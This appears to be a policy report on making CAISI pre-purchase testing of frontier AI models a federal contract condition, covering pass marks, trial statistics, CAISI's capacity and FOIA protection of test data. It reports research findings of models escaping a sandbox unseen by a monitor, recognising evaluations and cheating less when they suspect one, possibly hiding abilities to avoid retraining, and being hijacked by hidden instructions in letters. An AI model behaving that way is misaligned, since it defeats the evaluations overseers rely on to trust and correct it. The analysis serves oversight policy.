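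HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes the voluntary reviews as backed by the threat of immediate export controls. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) sees the episode as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control". CAISI's tests apparently didn't prompt the June controls, but officials could react the same way to anything CAISI finds. A developer might therefore prefer a published pass mark to an access-only condition with unpredictable consequences.

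### The case for a pass mark

A pass mark would block the purchase of a failing model even when a busy official wanted it because it was the cheapest. It would also suit agencies that can't interpret a technical report. Tillipman notes that purchasing teams generally lack the staff and test environments to judge a frontier model's cyber capabilities. Most of these teams could check whether a model had passed.

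Requiring a passing result would mean first deciding what counts as a failure, which is hardest when the dangerous ability is one that agencies also want. If GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on AISI's hardest range counted as a failure, agencies that defend networks could not buy one of the best tools for finding their own weaknesses. Another part of Trump's June order directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help agencies and infrastructure operators get cybersecurity tools, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models", so officials would have to treat the "covered" label as both a warning about a model and a reason to use it.

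It makes more sense to set the pass mark for safeguards and behaviour, and to vary it with the purchase. The pensions bureau's caseworkers never need help with hacking, so the bureau can require the product to refuse to give it. A cyber defence team would want those refusals switched off, so its pass mark should depend on whether the model attacks only systems it has permission to attack.

Even a sensible measure needs an exact definition. AISI tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, could escape a weakly protected sandbox (a closed environment for running software) without alerting a monitor that checked only its actions. The model succeeded in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the success rate across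 all runs is about 16%. The model would therefore pass a 20% limit only if refusals were counted.

### How many clean trials would a pass need?

Suppose CAISI tests how often hidden instructions in a claimant's letter would hijack the bureau's model. It runs *n* trials, each with a different letter, and none of them hijacks the model. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

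To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, CAISI needs enough trials that a model with a 1% rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. That means 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or *n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, so CAISI needs 299 clean trials. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rates that the result rules out, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
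| 12 | Above 22% |
| 43 | Above 6.7% |
| 299 | 1% and above |
| 2,995 | 0.1% and above |

AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra and its 43 runs of Mythos 5 in July are at the small end of this table. If all 43 Mythos 5 runs had been clean, the true rate of unsanctioned actions could still have been as high as 6.7%. The nine bad runs that Anthropic counted suggest a true rate of roughly 11% to 35% under those conditions. A few dozen trials were enough to show that the model had a serious problem, but a clean result from that many trials would not have ruled one out.

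The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% failure rate would matter to the bureau. If each of its 8,000 caseworkers ran 20 files a day through the model and one file in 10,000 contained hidden instructions, the model would face 16 attacks a day. An attack would succeed about once a week at the 1% rate and about once every two months at 0.1%.

The cost of running more trials is manageable. If each trial cost $168, the median for a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest network, 299 trials would cost about $50,000 and 2,995 about $500,000. Testing a model on letters should cost far less than letting it attack a network for 15 hours.

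Requiring a perfect record would also unfairly reject some good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% standard, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. CAISI could instead run 473 trials and allow one failure, which gives the same confidence and cuts the model's chance of rejection to about 8%.

Allowing retests would make it easier for a model to pass by luck. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If its developer could take the test ten times without changing the model, the chance of at least one pass would be about 40%. CAISI would have to count the failures from all attempts, or allow a retest only after the developer had changed the model.

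### When a model recognises the test

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sending the same letter 299 times would reveal little more than sending it once. A model that detects when it is being tested creates a similar problem, because this can change its behaviour in every trial.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some were weakening faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 reports that in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

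In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so only the trials in which it doesn't suspect one show how it would behave in actual use. If it suspected a test in 96% of 299 trials, only about 12 would be informative, and 12 trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of 20%. CAISI would need nearly 7,500 trials to get 299 informative ones. It would also have to identify those trials, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

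A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting differently, and the evidence on how much behaviour changes is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment with a task on which models often cheat. Adding one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

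If the result holds up, it would complicate an agency's efforts to score models against each other. The older model cheated more than seven times as often as the newer one with the extra line, but less than twice as often without it.

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company gave little or no estimate of whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Without that estimate, an agency cannot correct a test score for the effect.

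OpenAI's researchers found the opposite gap in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026). All six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* likewise concludes that the effect of eval awareness depends on what a model thinks the environment is for.

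A pass-fail condition would give models a clue to what the tests are for. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may hide a dangerous ability if it realises that revealing that ability could lead to retraining or withdrawal. A model may also act more trustworthy than usual if it infers that it has to look safe before its developer can release it. Future models' training data will probably include descriptions of federal contract rules, and a rule that made sales depend on passing would make that inference easier than one that required only access.

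Järviniemi and colleagues concluded from their study of Mythos 5 that bad behaviour is still important evidence of a failure even when a model thinks the situation is not real. An agency could therefore refuse a model over specified failures without treating a clean result as proof of safety. CAISI's report would then give the number of trials and failures and not use the word "passed".

### What could a rejected bidder challenge?

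If the condition required only access, Ellery and the bureau would have little to argue about after a rejection. The only question would be whether CAISI had the model on time, and records would usually settle it. To challenge the condition itself as unreasonable, Ellery would normally have to protest before offers were due.

A published pass mark would give Ellery more to contest. It could argue that the bureau had relied on results for an older version, had counted refusals in a way the solicitation didn't mention, or had allowed Northgate a retest but denied Ellery one. It would have more trouble arguing that CAISI had chosen the wrong letters for a hijacking test, because the Government Accountability Office and the courts usually accept an agency's technical judgement if it is reasonable and on record. Ellery could cite Hsu and Arnesen's finding that models sometimes do worse in tests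 than at work, but it would need evidence about its own model.

If the standard were classified, Ellery might learn only that it had lost. Tillipman expects that bidders could use ordinary protests to challenge the visible terms of a solicitation, the agency's evaluation and a bidder's exclusion, but not necessarily the classified benchmark behind them. Under Trump's order, officials share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A lawyer with a security clearance might be allowed to read the threshold, but could not discuss it with the Ellery engineers who could judge whether it made sense.

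Some developers could not protest, because normally only an actual or likely bidder can. The developer of Northgate's model would depend on Northgate to protest, and Northgate might find it easier to offer a different model.

Protests are also slow compared with AI releases. The Government Accountability Office has 100 days to decide one, and by then Ellery may have replaced the model in dispute. If Ellery won, the usual remedy would be a new evaluation, after which Ellery could still lose the contract.

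A technical appeal would suit most disputes better. The bureau could promise that any bidder that fails will get a copy of the trials its model failed, without classified details, and a second test by different evaluators before the award. The letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation contains no right of appeal. Anthropic's framework includes fast court review as an option, along with a rule that the agency hold models of equal capability to the same standard. Ellery could use that rule only if it found out how its competitors' models had done.

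## Does CAISI have the staff, money and independence for mandatory testing?

CAISI probably doesn't have enough staff to offer every failed bidder a second test by different evaluators. If Congress at least doubled its budget, the office could manage a testing condition limited to major new models, but one that covered every update would overwhelm it. More money would not make CAISI independent, because political appointees could still replace its director, stop its reports and change who supervises its staff.

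### A $10 million office

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call. CAISI's budget is about an eighth of that of its British counterpart, AISI, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, which implies that AISI receives roughly $80 million a year.

There seems to be no reliable public figure for the size of CAISI's staff, but its $10 million budget sets a limit. If each employee cost $250,000 a year and CAISI bought nothing else, that would pay for 40 people. But testing also requires computing power and secure offices. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy memo with figures from mid-2025, proposes an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff and a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year. At that rate of roughly $0.8 million to $1 million per technical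 employee, $10 million pays for 10 to 12. CAISI probably has between 10 and 40 staff, plus any evaluators that other agencies lend.

With these resources, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements in August 2024. That is a lot for a small office, though NIST did not say how long the evaluations took.

Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI by statute would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. He called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it, admitting that nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on "critical technical experts". Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, supported more money but didn't want the figure to endanger the bill. Even if the bill passed, Congress would still have to appropriate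 the money each year.

Some supporters of CAISI rarely ask for bigger government. *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, argues that the office has the right focus but too little capacity. OpenAI has also asked for more funding for CAISI.

### How much work would the condition create?

The answer depends mostly on what counts as a new model. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

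- Ten developers want federal customers: the five with CAISI agreements, Amazon, Meta, and three newcomers such as Ellery.
- Each developer makes 26 releases a year, of which four are major new models and the rest are updates.
- A full test occupies five people for four weeks, which just fits into a 30-day window. A short retest takes four staff-weeks.
- Each evaluator spends 30 weeks a year on these tests. The rest goes on building new tests, examining foreign models, and leave.
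- Each evaluator costs what the memo's figures imply, including computing and support.

| What CAISI tests | Tests a year | Staff-weeks | Evaluators | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major models only | 40 | 800 | 27 | $22–28 million |
| Major models in full, updates briefly | 260 | 1,680 | 56 | $47–58 million |
| Every release in full | 260 | 5,200 | 173 | $145–179 million |

Obernolte's $20 million would fall slightly short of the first row. His $100 million would cover the second row comfortably but not the third.

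These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A test on a ready-made cyber range can take days, while a trial with human participants can take months. The memo's costs also cover emergency response and long-term research, which a testing office might not need.

However, the table covers only developers' releases. The pensions bureau's sample clause calls for a test of the complete product, and Northgate's product includes tools that the model's developer did not supply. If 50 resellers each needed one short retest a year, CAISI would need about seven more evaluators.

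The 30-day window adds to the problem because releases don't arrive evenly. If all 27 evaluators in the first row stopped their other work, they could run five tests at once. With 40 major releases a year arriving at random, CAISI would have more than five open tests about 12% of the time. Developers like to respond to a rival's launch with their own, so the real peaks would probably be worse. CAISI would have to keep spare staff for busy months or sometimes finish late.

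### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, then dropped him within days. Accounts of the reason differ. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) cites a department official who said the department had decided to "move in a different direction" and had picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that officials removed him after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the government. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, and says he lasted four days.

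If the Post is right, the decision will make hiring harder. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned at a company that builds them. Agencies usually handle conflicts of interest by keeping officials away from decisions about former employers. Ruling out everyone who has worked for an unpopular developer would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that operates federal research centres, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the post was still vacant, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was filling in.

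Meanwhile, CAISI had largely stopped publishing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June Wall Street Journal report that officials had imposed the pause while they carried out Trump's order. There was at least one exception, the July assessment of Kimi K3.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about the reported halt, his office announced on June 30 (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In the letter (*CAISI Letter*, 2026), he credited CAISI with showing the public how leading Chinese models compare with American ones. CAISI's reports would matter more under a testing condition, because they are one of the few ways outsiders can see whether it treats competing companies alike.

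Budd wrote to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both to help manage CAISI around April, according to The Information, whose account Reuters summarised in October. The Information also reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

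### Is closeness to the White House a problem?

Critics told the Associated Press they feared the White House would politicise decisions about cybersecurity and bioweapons, or officials would soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because an office whose findings reach the president's advisers quickly has more influence, and those advisers have more reason to care what it finds.

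The Associated Press gave no example of an altered finding, and CAISI had little formal independence to lose, since it already answered to Lutnick, a political appointee. The change still matters because the White House has been directly involved in disputes with Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) traced the June shutdown of the company's models partly to personality clashes. A White House official replied that innovation was the administration's top priority and that "our hands were tied".

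A testing condition would give officials a quiet way to punish a developer. Without changing any test results, they could move the company's model to the back of the queue so that it missed the deadline for bids.

CAISI could make favouritism harder by testing models in the order they arrive and publishing the average wait. Congress could give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for misconduct or neglect, although the Supreme Court has been sceptical of such limits on a president's power to remove officials.

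### Who else could pay for the tests or run them?

**Fees** could let CAISI pay for more evaluators without waiting for Congress to appropriate the money. On the assumptions above, a full test would cost about $560,000 to $690,000, or roughly 1% of the $60 million that Ellery spends on training. NIST already charges for calibrating instruments, and drug companies have paid fees towards the Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 in return for target review times. Fees would make CAISI less neutral, because it would depend on a handful of large companies for money. Charging a fixed price, due whatever the result, would limit their influence. Fees would not shorten the time it takes to train evaluators.

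**Federally funded research centres** are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. Besides MIT Lincoln Laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists suggests MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute as assessors. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres aren't neutral in every dispute, because the Defense Department would choose the assessors under this proposal, and it buys AI models and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Passing work between a centre and the deciding agency would also use up part of a 30-day window.

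**Accredited private testers** could add capacity quickly once the government had rules for approving them. Irregular and other firms already test frontier models for developers. To keep developers from picking lenient testers, CAISI could choose the tester and bill the developer. Security is harder to fix, because each additional firm with access to a version of a model with reduced safeguards is another place where an attacker might get hold of it.

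The Energy Department could lend CAISI its classified computers. The memo recommends arranging this within the first six months, since NIST already works with the department's laboratories. That would be much faster than building a secure centre for CAISI, which accounts for part of the memo's estimated set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million. The memo cites an estimate that CAISI would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train one Llama model. The expense comes from protecting models' weights against foreign governments, so a contract condition that leaves the weights with the developer, as the sample clause does, would avoid much of it. If CAISI borrowed the department's computers, its tests would have to compete with the laboratories' own work for computing time.

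The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than any civilian agency and already runs the classified benchmark under Trump's order. It would be a good adviser on cyber tests but a poor choice to run all of them. A contracting officer without a security clearance could not read a classified result. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may have reason to withhold a weakness that CAISI would tell the developer to fix.

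CAISI could also share more work with AISI, as the two did in 2024. This would add experienced evaluators almost at once, but some agencies would not want a foreign government, even a close ally, to examine a product they planned to use for defence.

Of these options, fees set by CAISI and computing time from the Energy Department would harm neutrality least. Research centres could run the tests that CAISI lacks the capacity to run. Private testers make more sense for short retests of updates than for the first test of a powerful new model.

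### What happens to a bidder when CAISI is late?

Suppose a testing condition brings in 40 major models a year while CAISI keeps to its past pace of about 24. After a year, 16 models are waiting, and a developer that joins the queue waits eight months for its test to begin. A developer that releases a major model every three months would release two newer ones in that time.

How a CAISI testing delay affects a bidder depends on the wording of the solicitation. If CAISI must have tested the model before the offer is due, Ellery loses the contract because of CAISI's backlog. If Ellery only has to give CAISI 30 days' access, it has complied after 30 days, even if CAISI has not opened the model. The sample clause works this way, so a delay would not lose Ellery the sale, but it would leave the bureau with an untested model.

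After the award, a delay in testing would hurt the contractor. Suppose Northgate has won the contract, which bars caseworkers from using the model until CAISI has tested it. The standard terms for commercial contracts excuse a contractor when the government causes the delay, so Northgate would not be in default. But if the bureau pays by use, Northgate earns nothing while it waits.

The bureau could decide in advance what to do if CAISI had not finished within 30 days. It could accept a comparable test from a research centre. If none was available, it could let caseworkers try the model on old claim files until a result arrived, without allowing the model to approve payments or send messages. This would be safer than treating the model as tested, and fairer to Ellery than rejecting its bid.

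Agencies should make an exception for security fixes, installing them the day they are released and having CAISI test them afterwards. If Northgate's supplier fixes a flaw that lets text in claimants' letters hijack the model, each day the bureau waits for CAISI's test would leave 8,000 caseworkers using a version that attackers already know how to exploit.

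## Would test results be protected from public release?

Federal law would probably protect most of what a developer gives CAISI. It is less certain to protect what CAISI's staff learn by testing the model, and the public could usually see most of the contract. Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone, including a competitor, can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. When only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release the rest if it can reasonably separate the two.

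### What the developer hands over

Besides access to the model, a developer might give CAISI a description of how the model works, the results of its own tests, or even the weights. Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information obtained from a person," and a company counts as a person.

Unpublished weights are probably a trade secret, which the federal appeals court in Washington defines roughly as a secret, commercially valuable formula or process for making a product. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, as the sample clause allows, CAISI has no copy for anyone to request. But the same court held in 2001 that an airbag's features and performance are not trade secrets. To keep its own hijacking figures from the public, a developer would have to show that they were confidential commercial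 information.

For decades, the meaning of "confidential" depended on whether a company had a choice about sharing the information. The Department of Justice traces this history in its *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, which mainly covers cases up to the end of 2022. In *National Parks* (1974), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected information if releasing it would make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would substantially harm the company's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* (1992), a case about safety reports that a nuclear industry institute had volunteered to regulators, the court limited that test to information the government had required. Volunteered information was confidential as long as the company didn't customarily publish it.

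Under those rules, a testing condition would have removed some of developers' protection, because courts generally treated information as compelled if a company had to supply it to win a contract.

The Supreme Court changed the test for confidentiality in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case that began when a South Dakota newspaper asked the Agriculture Department how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. Six justices voted to drop the requirement of competitive harm, according to SCOTUSblog's *Court gives broad meaning to “confidential” in FOIA exemption*. Information is now confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The same definition applies whether the company submitted the information voluntarily or was required to.

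Turning voluntary tests into a contract condition would therefore weaken protection under Exemption 4 only slightly. A badly written clause could also endanger that protection. The Supreme Court did not decide whether information must be given under an assurance of privacy to count as confidential, but lower courts have refused to treat information as confidential when the agency had announced that it would disclose the material. If the pensions bureau stated in its solicitation that it might publish whatever it received, the developer could lose its claim to confidentiality.

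The condition could also make it harder to prove harm. Since 2016, an agency has been able to withhold a record only if it foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. Courts in Washington and New York look for real harm to the company's business, but a federal court in California considered the loss of secrecy sufficient. In Washington courts, agencies have also argued that a release would discourage other companies from sharing information. That argument is weaker when developers must share information to sell to the government, although CAISI could reply that they might still withhold anything the clause did not require.

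Developers' own publications could be a bigger problem. OpenAI, for example, has published figures on how often its models refuse cyber jailbreaks. A developer that routinely publishes one kind of result will struggle to claim that later results of that kind are private. The developer could answer that it publishes only selected figures about finished products and keeps the rest secret, but it would need evidence of that practice.

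The information must also be commercial in itself. The D.C. Circuit held in 2023 that commercial consequences from its release are not enough. In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that reports on the makeup of federal contractors' workforces were not commercial, so Exemption 4 did not protect them. Figures on how well a product resists attack should pass this test. A developer would have more trouble protecting a record of a model misbehaving during an experiment, since the potential for embarrassment doesn't make information commercial.

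### What CAISI finds out for itself

Exemption 4 does not cover information that the government generates. The Office of Information Policy's *OIP Guidance*, an older Justice Department document, applies this rule even to "extremely valuable information generated at great expense". The exemption might therefore not cover the score from a CAISI test.

The closest precedent is a 1969 case in which Consumers Union, which publishes product ratings, sought the Veterans Administration's test results for hearing aids. A federal court in New York held that Exemption 4 did not cover the results because the agency had not obtained them from a person. Manufacturers had supplied the hearing aids, but government staff had tested them with their own expertise and equipment. In 1999 a Washington court similarly refused to apply Exemption 4 to a health department audit because it contained the government's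 own analysis.

Developers would prefer the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in a 2004 case about raisins. Agriculture Department inspectors had recorded the weight, colour, size, sugar content and moisture of raisins at a company's plant. The court decided that the inspectors had obtained this information from the company, even though they had written it down themselves.

A case about Boeing's 737 MAX airliner falls between the two. A passengers' group asked for the Federal Aviation Administration's records on its approval of changes to the aircraft. A Washington court let the agency withhold its own comments where they contained Boeing's information or would let a reader work it out. The appeals court upheld the decision in 2023.

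A CAISI hijacking test looks most like the hearing-aid test. The developer supplies the model, and CAISI writes the attacks, runs them and counts the failures. Under the Boeing reasoning, a transcript of the model's internal reasoning would still be well protected, because it could reveal how the developer trained the model. CAISI would have a weaker case for withholding a bare failure rate, because a reader could learn little about the design from it.

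The bureau could not reliably solve this by getting CAISI's findings through the developer. Courts look for the original source of the information, and a requester could ask CAISI for its copy anyway.

Congress partly closed this gap for cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs, the kind of contract CAISI has with Scale AI. An agency may withhold the results of CRADA research for up to five years if they would have been trade secrets or confidential commercial information had the company supplied them. That would outlast the commercial life of almost any current model. A separate rule protects confidential information the company itself supplies and has no five-year limit.

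CAISI can use this protection only if it tests under a CRADA. NIST lists a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit, but has not said whether the frontier developers' testing agreements take this form. The law excludes procurement contracts from its definition of a CRADA, so a requester might argue that a test required for a sale is part of a purchase and is not covered. CAISI could reply that it has a research agreement with the developer, and that the bureau's contract with Northgate is separate. Even if the protection applies, the agency may choose not to withhold the results.

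Two other exemptions could cover parts of a report:

- **Exemption 1** protects properly classified information, whoever produced it. CAISI could use it for tests of help with weapons, but probably not for a routine test of a pensions assistant.
- **Exemption 5** protects internal discussion before a decision, such as an analyst's draft. It gives less protection to plain facts or to a final report that officials adopt as the reason for their decision. CAISI also shares its findings with the developer, which has its own interests, so a court might not treat the report as internal. Exemption 5 can protect commercial information the government generates while awarding a contract, but that protection normally ends with the award.

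### The contracting file

The public could probably read the testing clause. In 2016 a federal court in New York held that terms the government had negotiated and agreed to were not information obtained from the contractors. But another statute keeps competitive proposals such as Northgate's out of FOIA unless the agency makes them part of the contract. If Northgate attached CAISI's report to its proposal and the bureau made the proposal part of the contract, that statute would no longer protect the report.

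Even a company's participation in a government programme can sometimes be confidential. In 2015 a Washington court let the Department of Homeland Security withhold the names of companies in a pilot security programme. But if the testing condition were published, a contract award would reveal that the model had met it.

### A request for one report

Suppose a reporter asks CAISI for its report on the model Northgate sold to the pensions bureau, and asks the bureau for the contract. The report has classified and unclassified parts. CAISI sent the model 299 letters containing hidden instructions, and three of the letters hijacked it. CAISI tested the model under an ordinary memorandum, not a CRADA.

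| Record | Probable outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing clause and total price | Release | The government agreed the terms |
| Version tested and date of the test | Release | The model is already on sale |
| Developer's description of its safeguards | Withhold | Confidential commercial information |
| Model's internal reasoning | Probably withhold | It could reveal how the developer trained the model |
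| Score of three failures in 299 trials | Dispute | CAISI produced it by testing the developer's product |
| The three successful letters | Dispute | CAISI wrote them, but they expose a weakness in the product |
| Results on biological weapons | Withhold | Classified |
| Drafts and staff emails | Mostly withhold | Internal discussion |

The three letters may be the most dangerous part of the file, but they could be among the hardest for CAISI to withhold. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the Navy could not use an exemption for internal personnel rules to withhold maps of possible explosion damage at a weapons depot. Agencies had relied on that exemption to withhold other security information too. To withhold the letters, CAISI would have to classify them, find a secrecy statute that covers them, or persuade a court that they reveal the developer's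 confidential information.

CAISI would normally have to notify the developer and consider its objections before releasing anything the developer might reasonably call confidential. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose business secrets without legal authority. Where Exemption 4 permits CAISI to withhold information, the act can require it to. The act would not protect a score that fell outside the exemption, because FOIA would then authorise its release. Courts have not settled whether the act still covers everything in Exemption 4 now that *Argus Leader* has widened the exemption.

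If CAISI decided to release the score, the developer could sue to stop it. The Supreme Court allowed such suits in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), in which Chrysler objected to the release of workforce reports it had filed as a federal contractor. The Court held that neither FOIA nor the Trade Secrets Act gave Chrysler a right to sue, but that a court could review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. The developer would therefore have to show that releasing the score was unlawful or unreasonable. If CAISI withheld the score, the reporter could sue, and CAISI would have to justify the exemption it claimed.

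Either suit could continue after the model is no longer in use. FOIA generally gives agencies 20 working days to answer a request, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Education Department took an average of 171 days to answer a simple one.

### The case for publishing

Someone claiming a pension cannot choose an office that uses a safer model, so the case for publishing a model's failure rate is stronger than it would be for a product that people can refuse. State governments and businesses considering the same model could use the result. Publication would also let outside researchers look for mistakes in CAISI's methods.

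In the June letter his office released, Senator Budd argued that public findings also help future researchers and the organisations that build tests. If CAISI published detailed findings only on downloadable Chinese models, the public could know more about models that agencies avoid than about those they buy.

The non-profit Protect Democracy is suing for the unpublished framework behind Trump's June order. Its case does not concern CAISI's test results, but it raises many of the same issues. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that companies cannot find out why they were excluded.

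Protect Democracy also points to the investigation of the July attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and two independent groups published an analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. They found that about 700 AI agents had taken part in the attack. This is good evidence that developers can publish useful detail about a serious failure within weeks, but weaker evidence for compulsory release, because OpenAI chose what to disclose.

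So far, the lawsuit has revealed little. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a first batch of 132 pages, nearly all of it redacted. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of another 30 records, totalling 60 pages, despite an agreement reached in September. Those records include the seven-page framework. Officials said in August that the framework was not classified, but the government now cites Exemption 1 among its reasons for withholding it.

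The other records include 28 messages identifying partners cleared for early access to a model. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government invoked Exemption 4 because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. CAISI might likewise argue that its reports contain information from developers. In early November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

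### The case for secrecy

Developers can fairly object that publishing a working attack would help criminals more than pension claimants. CAISI cannot limit who reads a record released under FOIA or how they use it. A score from a version with reduced safeguards could also mislead customers, who would never use that version. Competitors might learn about an unreleased model's strengths or copy a method of protecting it. Developers who expected CAISI to publish everything would have a reason to share as little as the contract allowed.

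These objections are strongest against publishing attack methods, internal reasoning and details of unreleased products. They are weaker against publishing the number of trials and failures for the product an agency is using, especially after the developer has had time to fix the flaws. The pensions bureau could avoid much of the dispute by having Northgate get the developer's consent in advance to publish those figures. The consent clause could also say that CAISI accepts the rest in confidence, although that promise would not override FOIA.

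### Leaks and theft

FOIA exemptions don't stop hackers or employees who leak files. Officials who break the Trade Secrets Act can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs, but the developer cannot make a leaked secret private again. In 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who ran the department that now houses CAISI. Budd's letter also warns that foreign adversaries could steal AI technology.

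Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use a reduced-safeguard version of the model through the developer's servers, without having the weights, until the developer noticed. A stolen report could reveal flaws that the developer had not yet fixed.

A contract condition would add to these risks if every agency that bought a model kept a full copy of CAISI's report. CAISI could instead send each agency only the scores and let a few of its officials read the details on CAISI's computers. CAISI could also decline developers' files that it does not need. It could not promise to destroy everything after the sale, because federal law controls when agencies may delete their records.

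## Which confidentiality laws could protect test data better?

Congress could close most of the gaps in FOIA's Exemption 4 by passing a confidentiality law for AI test data. Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold records that another statute protects, so such a law could cover CAISI's own findings as well as a developer's files. Existing confidentiality laws are a poor fit for this data, mainly because Congress wrote several of the strongest for information that companies submit voluntarily.

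### What Congress has to write

To qualify under Exemption 3, a statute must leave the agency no choice about withholding, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of material to withhold. The federal appeals court in Washington also looks for language about secrecy in the statute's text, according to the Department of Justice's *Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*. In 2002, the court held that the Endangered Species Act did not qualify because nothing in it refers to withholding information.

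An executive order is not normally enough to withhold records under FOIA Exemption 3. Courts have accepted one where Congress had written the secrecy rule itself and authorised the president to keep it in force after the statute lapsed. Trump could order CAISI to keep its reports confidential, but the order alone would not give CAISI an Exemption 3 defence in court.

Since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, a new secrecy law must also cite the paragraph of FOIA that contains Exemption 3. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act and Nondisclosure Provisions in Other Federal Laws* (2010) explains that Congress added this rule because exemptions were multiplying and people feared agencies would withhold information they should share.

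Courts have disagreed about whether a disclosure restriction still applies if Congress omits the citation to Exemption 3. The leading cases concern a 2012 spending law that restricted the release of gun-tracing data without citing it. The appeals court in New York enforced the restriction, reasoning that a later statute must take effect whatever an earlier one required, according to the Department of Justice's case summary, *Everytown for Gun Safety Support Fund v. ATF* (2020). The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, over a dissent, in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. USDOJ* (2021). The government later argued in a brief in *Lindsay Poland v. ATF* (2023) that the Ninth Circuit had left the question open. Congress can avoid this dispute by including the citation.

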